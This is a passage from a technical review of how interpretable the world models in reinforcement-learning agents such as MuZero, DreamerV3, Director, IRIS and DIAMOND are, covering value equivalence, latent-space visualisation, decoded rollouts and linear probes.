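| 2 | (1,3) | (3,3) | 0.66 |
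| 3 | (2,3) | (2,3) | 0.73 |
| 4 | (2,4) | (2,4) | 0.81 |

In Model B, the agent jumps across the room on its first move, and the model is wrong about 23 of the grid's 72 transitions. Yet it gives every cell the correct value, because a cell and its mirror image are equally far from the goal. Under the policy that always goes west, both models give every cell a value of 0. The values for these two policies are therefore not enough to tell which model is true.

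The two models would give different values under a third policy. Suppose the agent behaves as before in the top and middle rows, but walks south into the wall forever if it is in the bottom row. The top left corner is still worth 0.53 in model A. In model B, the agent lands in the bottom row after one move and never leaves, so the corner is worth 0.

In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. Under the looser definition, several models can remain even when every policy is included. Suppose the grid also had a sealed pit of two cells. No policy could reach the goal from either cell, so both would always be worth 0, and a model could predict one in place of the other without getting any value wrong. Grimm and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a model may also assign any dynamics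 to features that never affect value, such as the background of an image.

This freedom does not harm planning. The 2021 paper proves that if a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss limits how far the model's values can be from the true ones. An agent could therefore play perfectly using a model that misdescribes what its moves do, and someone reading the model could not tell this from the agent's results.

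### Pictures of the latent space

MuZero may not learn a strange model, even though value equivalence permits one. To see what it learns, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained small agents on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. Two numbers, position and velocity, describe the car completely. The agents' latent states had only four or eight numbers. The researchers reduced each latent state to three numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

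At the start of training, nearly all the latent states were in the same place. They gradually spread out into a bent and stretched version of the grid of positions and velocities, although neither quantity appears in the loss.

The distortions followed a pattern. Some states have almost the same position and velocity but very different values, because the car would need a long detour to get from one to the other. MuZero placed these far apart and grouped states that the car can move between quickly. De Vries and colleagues conclude that it had recovered essential parts of the dynamics. They also note that MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in the dynamics tend to have similar values too. The pictures therefore can't show whether MuZero was tracking the dynamics or the values.

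De Vries and colleagues then traced a successful drive through the latent space, first by encoding every real observation with h, then by encoding only the first observation and letting g predict the later latent states. The two paths should have described the same drive, but they separated, and the predicted path seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space. They saw this repeatedly in different experiments.

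This makes the latent space harder to label in practice. A probe trained to read the car's position from encoded states might fail on predicted ones even if the predictions are accurate, because g could represent the position in a different code. In one test, the agents saw the real state only once every several steps and relied on the model in between. All of them still solved the task with gaps of up to ten steps, although they had been trained to predict only three steps ahead.

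Penalizing the distance between the two paths brought them together. A second penalty, which trained the model to reconstruct the observation as models trained on images often do, also helped. Both penalties sped up learning on MountainCar, but neither improved results on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An agent with the distance penalty and four latent numbers still solved MountainCar with gaps of 200 steps, though this result comes from a single run.

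The projection limits what we can conclude from these pictures. Reducing eight numbers to three discards five directions, and printing the result on a page hides a sixth. Two latent states that differ only in a discarded direction land on the same point, even if f gives them different values. States that are close together can't end up far apart, because this kind of projection never increases distances. The gap between the two paths is therefore real, but the apparent groups are less certain. De Vries and colleagues chose small environments for this reason and say it would make little sense to project the latent states of an Atari game into three dimensions.

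### Testing the model on unfamiliar policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the model's predictions directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a game about landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they ran the same sequence of actions in the real environment and in the model, and measured the error as the difference in total discounted reward.

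Jinke He and colleagues first tested the easiest case, the agent's own behaviour. The model's errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the limit of 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. They conclude that the model is not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

Next, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. The researchers plot the errors but don't give a typical size, and they warn against comparing errors from different stages of training, because the agent visits different states at each stage.

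They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. These evaluations had large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Such errors limit how much the agent can improve by planning, because the search won't reliably choose a better policy if the model misestimates its value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

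To see how such errors affect planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates in the search with random rollouts in the learned model. They then compared a search guided by the policy prior with one that started with all actions equally likely. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true dynamics did. It never beat the policy network in Breakout.

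The prior helps because the scoring formula gives almost no bonus to an action with a prior of, say, 0.01, so the search rarely enters the parts of the model where errors are largest. In Cart Pole, the researchers confirmed that the branches explored with the prior had smaller prediction errors than those explored without it. They suggest that MuZero's model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies, rather than by simulating the game.

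That may not be true of board games, which He and colleagues didn't test. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still did as well as AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator. But this search used both the policy prior and the value network, so the result doesn't show that the model is accurate for moves MuZero would never consider.

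People often want to ask about these moves. Sreedharan and colleagues' explanations, for instance, depend on the model's prediction for the action the user had in mind, and MuZero's model is least reliable for actions its policy almost never takes.

### Recovering the dynamics from values

Some researchers argue that agents that estimate values without an explicit dynamics model still learn how their environment works. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) takes an agent trained with PPO on the survival game Crafter, changes one detail of a state and records how the predicted value changes. It concludes that the value function forms a world model. A change in the predicted value shows that the agent's estimate depends on that detail. But the two models of the grid had identical values and different transitions, so values for one task may not be enough to recover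 what each action does.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out when values are enough. Their method, P-learning, starts from an agent's action values, its policy and the known rewards, then searches for transitions that make the Bellman equation hold:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

Here g is one of the goals the agent has learned to pursue, and each goal gives one equation in the same unknown transitions P.

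In the grid, going east from the top left corner is worth 0.53, so the next cell must be six steps from the goal. This is true of (1,2), (3,2) and (2,1). Suppose the agent has also learned to reach (1,3), at the top right of the same room. For that goal, going east is worth 0.9, so the next cell must be one step from (1,3), and (1,2) is the only one of the three that is.

Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without chance, a single goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. If every cell had a slightly different reward, no two cells would give the same number in the brackets. The usual reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is one of the exceptions. With chance, the method has to recover a whole set of probabilities for each action, and the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. In practice, they needed 1 goal in an ordinary version of Four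 Rooms, 4 in a windy one and 20 in one with random teleportation.

They also trained an agent to control Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using only four target positions for its fingertip. Its action values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. A new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model performed almost optimally at reaching a target velocity, a task the original agent had never practised. Across networks of different sizes, better agents almost always yielded more accurate models, which suggests that the accuracy comes from the agent and not just the extraction method.

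MuZero is a harder case. Chess is finite and has no chance moves, but its only reward is −1, 0 or 1 at the end of the game, so many positions share the same value. Letcher and colleagues haven't tested their method on very large finite environments, and they assume that the agent observes the full state.

### Recovering the dynamics from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use even less information. They show that an agent's choices alone determine an approximate model of its environment if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. The environment must be finite and fully observed and have fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The goals include sequences of up to n subgoals, and the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

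The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose the floor is slippery, so a step east succeeds with an unknown probability. One goal might be to succeed more than k times in ten attempts, and the other to succeed k times or fewer. If a capable agent prefers the first goal for k = 6 and the second for k = 7, the probability is around 0.7.

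The error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, sequences of 51 subgoals guarantee an error of at most 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error rises to 0.14. For rare transitions, the error can still be large relative to the probability being estimated. Richens and colleagues also prove that the method can't work for an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can behave optimally whatever the exact probabilities are.

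In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered transitions had a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary MuZero agent, which pursues one fixed objective in each game and can't be given another.

Both methods express the recovered model in states that the researcher supplies, and neither translates the agent's latent vectors. For Four Rooms, the result is a table of cells and moves that anyone can check. For Reacher, the inputs and outputs are joint angles and velocities, so a person can look up the effect of a given push, but the function that computes it may not be readable. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

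## DreamerV3 and Director: turning latent states back into pictures

Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 trains its world model to rebuild each image from the latent state. The network that does this, the decoder, also works on states that the model has only predicted, so a person can view an imagined future as a series of images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned sequence of easier tasks.

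### Six parts of a world model

DreamerV3's world model is a recurrent state-space model, which has six parts:

```
sequence model:      h       from the previous h, z and action
encoder:             z       from h and the current image
dynamics predictor:  z       from h alone
reward predictor:    reward  from h and z
continue predictor:  whether the episode goes on, from h and z
decoder:             image   from h and z
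```

The vector h is the model's memory, which the sequence model updates after every action. The encoder combines h with the current image to produce z, a set of variables that each take one of several categories. Together, h and z make up the latent state.

The dynamics predictor estimates z before the image arrives. If the agent in the one-door grid stands beside the door and steps east, the predictor should give a high probability to the z that the encoder produces at the door. In imagination there is no image, so the model samples z from this estimate, passes it to the sequence model and repeats this at each step.

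Training minimises three losses:

loss = prediction + dynamics + 0.1 · representation

The prediction loss penalizes errors in the image, the reward and the continue signal. The dynamics loss trains the predictor to match the encoder's z, and the representation loss trains the encoder to produce a z that is easier to predict. The dynamics and representation losses use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and neither has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat.

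Suppose z had only one variable and the encoder was certain of its category. If the predictor gave that category a probability of 1/2, the divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and training would not push it lower. If the probability were 1/4, the divergence would be about 1.39 nats, and training would push it lower. The threshold keeps the model from removing z's information about the image to make z perfectly predictable.

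DreamerV3's dynamics loss also directly penalises the kind of gap that de Vries and colleagues found in MuZero, where predicted latent states ended up in a different region from encoded ones.

Hafner and colleagues blocked some of DreamerV3's training signals on 14 tasks to test which ones mattered. Performance depended mainly on reconstructing the input and much less on predicting rewards and values. The signal that makes the latent states viewable therefore also contributes most to the agent's success.

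Two further networks control behaviour. The critic estimates the return from a latent state, and the actor chooses an action. Both train on short imagined sequences of latent states, and neither receives the decoded images. When the agent acts in the environment, the actor picks each action from the current latent state without looking ahead. A decoded rollout therefore shows what the world model predicts will follow from a given series of actions, not a plan that the agent consulted before it moved.

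### Watching an imagined future

Hafner and colleagues produced such a rollout by giving the model five images from a three-dimensional maze and the actions that came next. The model predicted the next 45 frames without seeing any more of the maze, and the decoder turned each latent state into an image. They did the same for a four-legged robot. A viewer can compare each predicted frame with the real one, which is much easier than comparing two latent vectors. Checking whether the rollouts follow the physics of a game such as Pong requires separate measurements.

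Some errors are easy to see. Jain, Sujit and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating*, examined DreamerV2, the previous version, in a game where the agent pushes shapes into a goal area and sees only its immediate surroundings. They gave the world model 15 frames and generated five rollouts of 35 more frames, using the same actions each time. Judging the rollouts by eye, they found that the shapes became distorted and sometimes changed colour, while their own model, which updates only part of its memory at each step, kept track of colours and positions.

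If a red square turns blue in a decoded rollout, the latent state may have lost the square's colour, or the decoder may have produced the wrong colour from a state that still encoded the right one. The image alone doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't show whether the mistake matters, because an actor whose choices don't depend on colour would behave the same way whether or not the latent state kept it.

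An accurate image can be just as uninformative about behaviour. Jain and colleagues added distractor objects to the game that looked like whitish cones and could not go into the goal area. The DreamerV2 agent tried to push them there anyway. A viewer could not have predicted this from a perfect picture of a cone, because the mistake was in what the agent did with it.

### Director's manager and worker

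An agent called Director uses the same kind of world model to make a hierarchy of skills visible. Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, built it on DreamerV2. It has a manager, which chooses goals, and a worker, which tries to reach them:

1. Every eight steps, the manager reads the latent state and outputs a code of eight symbols. Each symbol has eight possible values, which gives about 16.8 million codes.
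2. Another network expands the code into a complete latent state of 1,024 numbers. This is the goal.
3. The worker receives the current latent state and the goal, and chooses the next eight actions.
4. The worker earns a reward for making the latent state resemble the goal. The manager earns the task reward, plus a small bonus when the agent reaches unfamiliar states.

The worker's reward compares the goal g with the new latent state s:

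reward = (g · s) / m²

where m is the length of the longer vector. With two numbers instead of 1,024, a goal of (3, 4) gives a reward of 1 if the state is also (3, 4). A state of (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so the reward falls to 0.5. A state of (−4, 3) is at right angles to the goal and earns 0.

In the language of options, each code selects an option that can start anywhere and lasts exactly eight steps, even if the worker hasn't reached its goal by then. The manager can choose goals much more than eight steps away, and Hafner and colleagues report that it often picks the most distant ones the worker can reach. The goal therefore shows where the worker is heading, but not necessarily where the option will end.

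The codes that Director's manager chooses would mean nothing to a person, but the goals are latent states, so the world model's decoder can turn them into images. People can view these goals without first collecting and averaging sample states, a step needed to view the symbols that Konidaris and colleagues derived.

### A purple wall, an object and a brown wall

In one of Director's tests, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a reward object. It receives images from its own camera and readings from its body, but no map or coordinates. The walls have different colours to help it work out where it is. Each episode lasts 3,000 steps, and the robot earns a reward only while it touches the object.

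In the medium-sized maze, the decoded goals first showed a purple wall in the middle. Once the robot had reached it, they showed the reward object and then the brown wall behind it. These images show how the manager divided up the route, which would be hard to work out from the forces on the robot's joints. They also show that the manager set many intermediate goals early in training, but needed fewer as the worker learned to reach distant ones.

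Director's hierarchy could be seen, and it also helped the agent solve mazes. Director learned to solve all four, while the ordinary Dreamer agent solved only the smallest.

Hafner and colleagues explain that aiming for the last goal, a brown wall, made the robot step onto the reward object in front of it. The decoded image is clear, but someone who saw only that image could reasonably conclude that the wall itself was the destination.

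The image also doesn't show which part of it is the goal. The goal might be for the robot to be near the brown wall, to face in that direction or to hold its body in a certain way. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest masks that would let the manager specify only the relevant parts of a state. They also suggest that the worker's reward may already let the manager leave some of the 1,024 numbers out of a goal by setting them to zero. If so, the decoder would still produce a complete image, which wouldn't show what the worker could ignore.

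In other tasks, the relevant part of the goal image is easier to guess. In Pong, the goals showed a higher score at the top of the screen, and the worker had to work out how to win points. In Crafter, they showed more wood and new tools in the inventory display, and at night a cave or small island where the agent could hide from monsters. In a three-dimensional arena, the worker reached the balloons shown in its goals even when the wall textures didn't match, so the walls were apparently irrelevant.

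A still image can't show some of the information in a latent state, such as velocity. For a simulated walking figure, the manager's decoded goals showed a forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think these goals probably also specified a high speed, because the latent state can contain velocity.

An intervention could settle some of these questions. In the maze, a researcher could change only the wall's colour in the goal and see whether the worker's route changed. If it didn't, the colour probably didn't matter for that goal.

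The standard Director worker learns only from the similarity reward, so it is trained only to reach the manager's goal. This was enough to solve many tasks, but on standard benchmarks the worker also needed the task reward to match DreamerV2. A worker trained with both rewards may depart from the manager's goal to earn more task reward, so the decoded image of that goal would explain less of what the worker does.

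### When the world model remembers and the actor forgets

A world model can also stay accurate on a task that the agent has stopped doing well. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in sequence. The world model continued to train on all the agent's earlier experience.

By the end, the agents had lost much of their ability in the second task, SimpleCrossing. Their average returns in three runs were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the pass mark of 0.6. To find out what they had forgotten, Nijjer compared the reward that the model predicted in successful moments with the reward it predicted in moments that earned nothing. The gap between the two was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times as large as it had been just after the agents learned the task. The model also predicted almost perfectly when an episode would end, and the critic still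 gave the old states high values.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to retrain the actor using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs. In one, the return rose to 0.84 and then dropped back to 0.38. Nijjer also tried generating many imagined sequences with the actor, scoring them with the world model, and training the actor to imitate the best quarter. This raised the return from 0.38 to 0.85 in one run, from 0.66 to 0.92 in another and from 0.66 to 0.85 in the third.

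The world model therefore still contained the information needed for the task. Two of the agents were already above the pass mark when retraining began, so they had not lost the skill completely. The evidence also comes from three runs in small grid worlds. It applies only when the agent keeps its old experience, because without it the world model lost its representations of the old task too.

Nijjer did not assess the decoded images. Even a sharp picture of SimpleCrossing would not show whether the actor could still cross, because the actor is a separate network. Explaining the agent's behaviour requires examining the actor as well.

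The latent vectors for old tasks also shifted during training. Parts of the world model that kept training adjusted to this shift, while a frozen network that took these vectors as input became less accurate. A decoder that trains along with the model can therefore keep producing readable pictures when a probe fitted earlier would need replacing.

Nijjer found another problem in a task where the agent has to get past lava. Almost all imagined sequences ended within the model's 15 predicted steps, but the first scoring method kept counting predicted values after the agent's imagined death. As a result, the agent walked into the lava in 10 to 38 percent of the sequences that the actor imitated. Nijjer fixed this by weighting each predicted reward by the probability that the episode was still running. Anyone viewing a decoded rollout also needs that probability, because the decoder can produce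 an image from a latent state that comes after the episode should have ended.

### Showing people the world the agent expected

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues use decoded images to answer a user who expected a different action. DreamerV3's world model can already predict what that action would have done. To explain why the agent didn't choose it, they add a reverse world model, which predicts the state that came before a given action and its result.

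They train the reverse model on the same recorded experience as the ordinary one, but with the order of events reversed and the rewards removed. To explain a missing action, the method works in two steps:

1. The ordinary model predicts the state that the user's preferred action would have produced.
2. The reverse model takes that result and the action, and generates an earlier state that could have led to it. The decoder turns this state into an image.

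For example, if an agent fails to use a stove that someone has moved, the image might show the stove in its old place. The idea is that a user who can't retrain the agent can still change its surroundings.

Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people online. They built a version of Crafter with a kitchen, where an agent had to make coffee from a fictional recipe that could include ingredients such as lava. They trained four agents, each in a room that never changed, and then altered the rooms so that the agents failed. Participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with an image of what the agent had expected, while the other 33 did not get these images.

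Participants then tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Change to the room | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
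| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was statistically significant in every scenario. People who saw the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort. They took about the same time, roughly three and a half minutes per scenario.

The first row is the most interesting because the missing object wasn't part of the recipe, so reasoning from the recipe wouldn't have led anyone to suspect it. Only one person in the group without images found the answer. The images helped ten people discover that the agent depended on something irrelevant to its task, though most of the group with images still missed it.

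The images' advantage is hard to interpret because no group in the study received an ordinary picture of the unaltered room. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents to be brittle, and each agent had seen only one arrangement of its room, so the expected state would usually look like the original room. Participants who received the generated images could therefore compare the altered room with something close to the original, while the others had no such reference. An ordinary picture might have helped them just as much, without a reverse world model.

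The reverse model generates a state from which the action could have led to the result, but the explanation also depends on the actor choosing that action in that state, which it may not do. It often will, because the training data come from the agent's own behaviour. Giving the generated state to the actor would show which action it chooses, but the method doesn't include this check. Singh and colleagues also didn't test whether participants could use what they had learned to change the agent's behaviour.

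### World models without a decoder

The decoder has a drawback, because the world model has to store whatever the image contains. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a four-pixel ball makes up only about 0.1 percent of the picture, while a moving background can fill most of it. Reproducing the background therefore reduces the reconstruction error far more than reproducing the ball does.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) tested for this problem by placing unrelated videos behind simulated robots. DreamerV3 focused on details of the videos and sometimes missed things it needed for the task. The paper's modified agent, also called MuDreamer, learns its latent states by predicting rewards, values, the end of the episode and the action just taken. It handled the distracting videos better than DreamerV3, performed about as well on a set of Atari games and trained faster.

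Removing reconstruction can also lead to collapse, where a model that only has to predict its own latent states makes the task trivial by giving every image the same state. MuDreamer needed an extra normalisation step to prevent this.

*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) instead trains the model to predict a vector that a separate part of the encoder computes from the next image. The loss adjusts only the prediction, not the vector, which helps avoid collapse. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) takes a related approach, aligning each latent state with an encoding of the current image while reducing repeated information between its parts.

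Hauri and Zenke compared several agents on Crafter, using a score that gives extra weight to rare achievements:

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| DreamerPro, an earlier version without reconstruction | 4.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without its new loss | 3.2% |

The difference between the top two could be due to chance, and DreamerV3 collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. The results show that an agent can do well in Crafter without reconstructing images, but its performance depends heavily on what replaces reconstruction.

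Reconstruction still has advantages elsewhere. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without a task reward, then measured how well the agents' world models supported particular tasks. DreamerV3 with reconstruction generally did better than two versions without it, especially when the agents worked from images and had no practice at the task. An exception was a walking robot that received joint readings instead of images, where R2-Dreamer's method could transfer well to new tasks.

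Without the decoder, people have no direct way to view a rollout. If Director were built on such a model, nobody could look at the goals it chose without another tool. The usual remedy is to train a separate decoder that reads the latent states but doesn't influence them. Burchi and Timofte did this for MuDreamer and obtained predictions of 59 future frames that looked similar to Dreamer's. Hauri and Zenke also added a decoder for viewing.

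An added decoder acts as a large probe. It can recover details that the latent state contains by accident, and it may fill gaps with whatever usually appears in such images. If a coin is missing from the picture, the latent state may not contain it, or the decoder may have failed to find it. But omissions can also be informative, which is less likely in DreamerV3 because its training rewards it for keeping everything. If MuDreamer's decoded images consistently left out the background video but showed the robot, this would suggest that its predictions depended more on the robot than on the background.

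## Whether latent states track the game or the physics: Breakout, Pong and CartPole

An added decoder is trained to reconstruct a whole image from a latent state, while an ordinary probe is trained to predict one quantity, such as the height of a ball. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted such probes to two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The probes recovered the positions of the ball and the paddle from both models. But a model can represent a ball's position and still predict its path badly, and later experiments on simple physical systems measured how large the gap between these abilities can be.

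### Finding the ball and the paddle

In IRIS, an encoder turns each image into a four-by-four grid of tokens, each with 512 possible values. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the tokens of the next image. DIAMOND generates the next image by starting from noise and removing it in stages. Its network compresses the image to a narrow middle layer, called the bottleneck, and then expands it again.

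Zhang recorded the activations of every layer on 10,000 frames from each game and took the true positions and scores from the Atari console's memory. For each layer and each quantity, Zhang fitted a linear probe and a small neural network, then evaluated both on held-out frames using R². An R² of 1 means the predictions are always right, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. The table gives the Breakout results from the best layer for each quantity.

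| Activations and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

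The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe on the raw pixels does just as well. Both therefore fail Li and colleagues' condition for a world model, which is that no equally simple function of the input gives the same answer. A probe on the pixels fails completely for the ball, so both models must have extracted its position from the image, though only roughly. An R² of 0.58 leaves 42 percent of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is still about 65 percent of the ball's usual distance from its average height. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, the linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

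These probes reveal little about how IRIS predicts. The encoder alone gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the encoder captures where things are and the transformer captures how they change, but adds that single-frame probes can't fully test this. The study also didn't probe for the ball's direction or speed. The encoder can't get either from a single image, but the transformer receives a sequence of images and needs both to predict the next one. A probe for direction would therefore have better tested whether the transformer had learned any dynamics.

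The results also depend on the layer and the type of probe. In DIAMOND, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position worked best at the bottleneck. In a later layer, its R² was −0.27, while a neural network probe reached 0.91 from the same activations. Zhang concludes that the later layer encodes the position nonlinearly. That may be right, but a neural network probe can also do part of the computation itself.

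### A bigger push changes more

Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses what the probes found. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations. Zhang pushed the activations h of one transformer layer along this direction w by an amount α:

h′ = h + α · w

Larger pushes changed the probabilities of the next tokens more. The correlation between push size and this change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, was 0.97 for each of the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this to confirm that the model uses these representations.

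A correlation this high is weak evidence that the direction encodes the ball, because almost any direction that affects the output could produce it. When a push is small and the network responds smoothly, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upward, the correlation between the size of a push and its square is already about 0.97.

Comparing the probe's direction with random ones of the same length would help, but Zhang reports no such comparison. Similar comparisons in language models have given mixed results. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a vector that makes GPT-2-XL's text angrier, but a random vector of the same size changed the model's token probabilities more. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing along the chosen direction changed how often a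 model declined to answer, while random directions had no clear systematic effect. The random vectors also need to be chosen with some care. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tests several kinds, including the difference between two real activations.

A better test is whether the output changes in the right way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies this test to a direction that supposedly encodes a person's year of birth in a language model, replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from a prompt about someone else. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move toward the other person's. In Breakout, a researcher could swap in the ball-position component from a frame where the ball is on the right and check whether the ball in IRIS's next image moves right by the expected distance.

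Zhang also found that a push of 40 along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the same push along a ball direction, and suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle. But both directions have a length of 1 in activation space, so equal pushes may not move the paddle and the ball equally far on the screen. A push of 40 might move the decoded paddle halfway across the screen and the decoded ball by a few pixels. The comparison needs pushes that correspond to equal distances in the game.

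Even the paddle pushes had little effect, with a divergence of 0.033. When Zhang replaced the token that covers part of the score and the bricks, the divergence exceeded 1 and about half of the predicted tokens changed. Replacing it with zero, an average or a random token gave similar results. This shows that IRIS depends on that part of the image, but doesn't show what information in it IRIS uses.

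### A readable ball in an unreliable game

Zhang's probes read the score almost perfectly from both IRIS and DIAMOND. Yet *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, shows Breakout frames generated by IRIS in which the bricks and score change inconsistently between frames. DIAMOND's frames didn't have this problem, and the score rose by 7 when the ball broke a red brick. The examples come from DIAMOND's developers and from separately trained copies of the models, but they suggest that probes can be equally accurate on two models when only one of them generates the score correctly.

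DIAMOND has trouble in Pong, where its probe for the ball did so well. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents, including DIAMOND and DreamerV3, froze their world models, and connected each model to a separate controller that had learned in the real game. In these rollouts, the player's paddle disappeared from DIAMOND's game and the ball disappeared from DreamerV3's. Rollouts with the agents' own policies had looked consistent, so a viewer who watched only those would have missed the faults.

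Lu and colleagues next trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game of Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The original DIAMOND agent had averaged 19.7, while the new policy averaged −9.6. For DreamerV3, the average fell from −5.5 to −20.9. These figures come from one training run per agent, and DIAMOND's new policy was erratic from one game of Pong to the next. Policies trained inside DreamerV3's frozen models did worse than the original agents in 23 of 26 Atari games.

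One possible explanation is that an agent doesn't normally need a model that works on its own. During ordinary training, the model keeps learning from new play, so it only has to be accurate for play similar to the current policy's. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but another agent, Simulus, didn't.

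Another explanation is that the ball is too small to affect an image loss much. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's pixels and compared models trained on the same recorded games. Scores rose from −9.6 to −1.0 for policies trained on images from DIAMOND's model, and from −19.2 to −13.4 for those trained on images from DreamerV3's. However, the penalty required someone to know in advance that the ball was important, and even the improved policies usually lost.

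Probes can also miss large differences in performance between versions of one model. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several versions of the LeWM model on PushT, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A linear probe recovered the true state with an R² of 0.90 from both the original and an improved version, but the original succeeded in 49.3 percent of attempts and the improved version in 92.7 percent.

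### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what a probe leaves out. Let s be the true state of the environment and f(s, a) the state that follows action a. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics model. The world model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

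1. f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action.
2. Different states always have different latent states.

Suppose the agent in the one-door grid is in the cell beside the door. We can get a latent state for the door either by encoding the current cell and having the model predict a step east, or by taking the step and encoding the new cell. The first condition requires both methods to give the same vector. An encoder that maps every cell to the same vector would also meet this condition, so the second condition requires the latent state to preserve all the information in the true state. A value-equivalent model like MuZero's doesn't have to meet either condition.

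To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, give the model the recorded actions and let it predict H steps without seeing any more observations. They then compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the one that the encoder produces from what really happened, z:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

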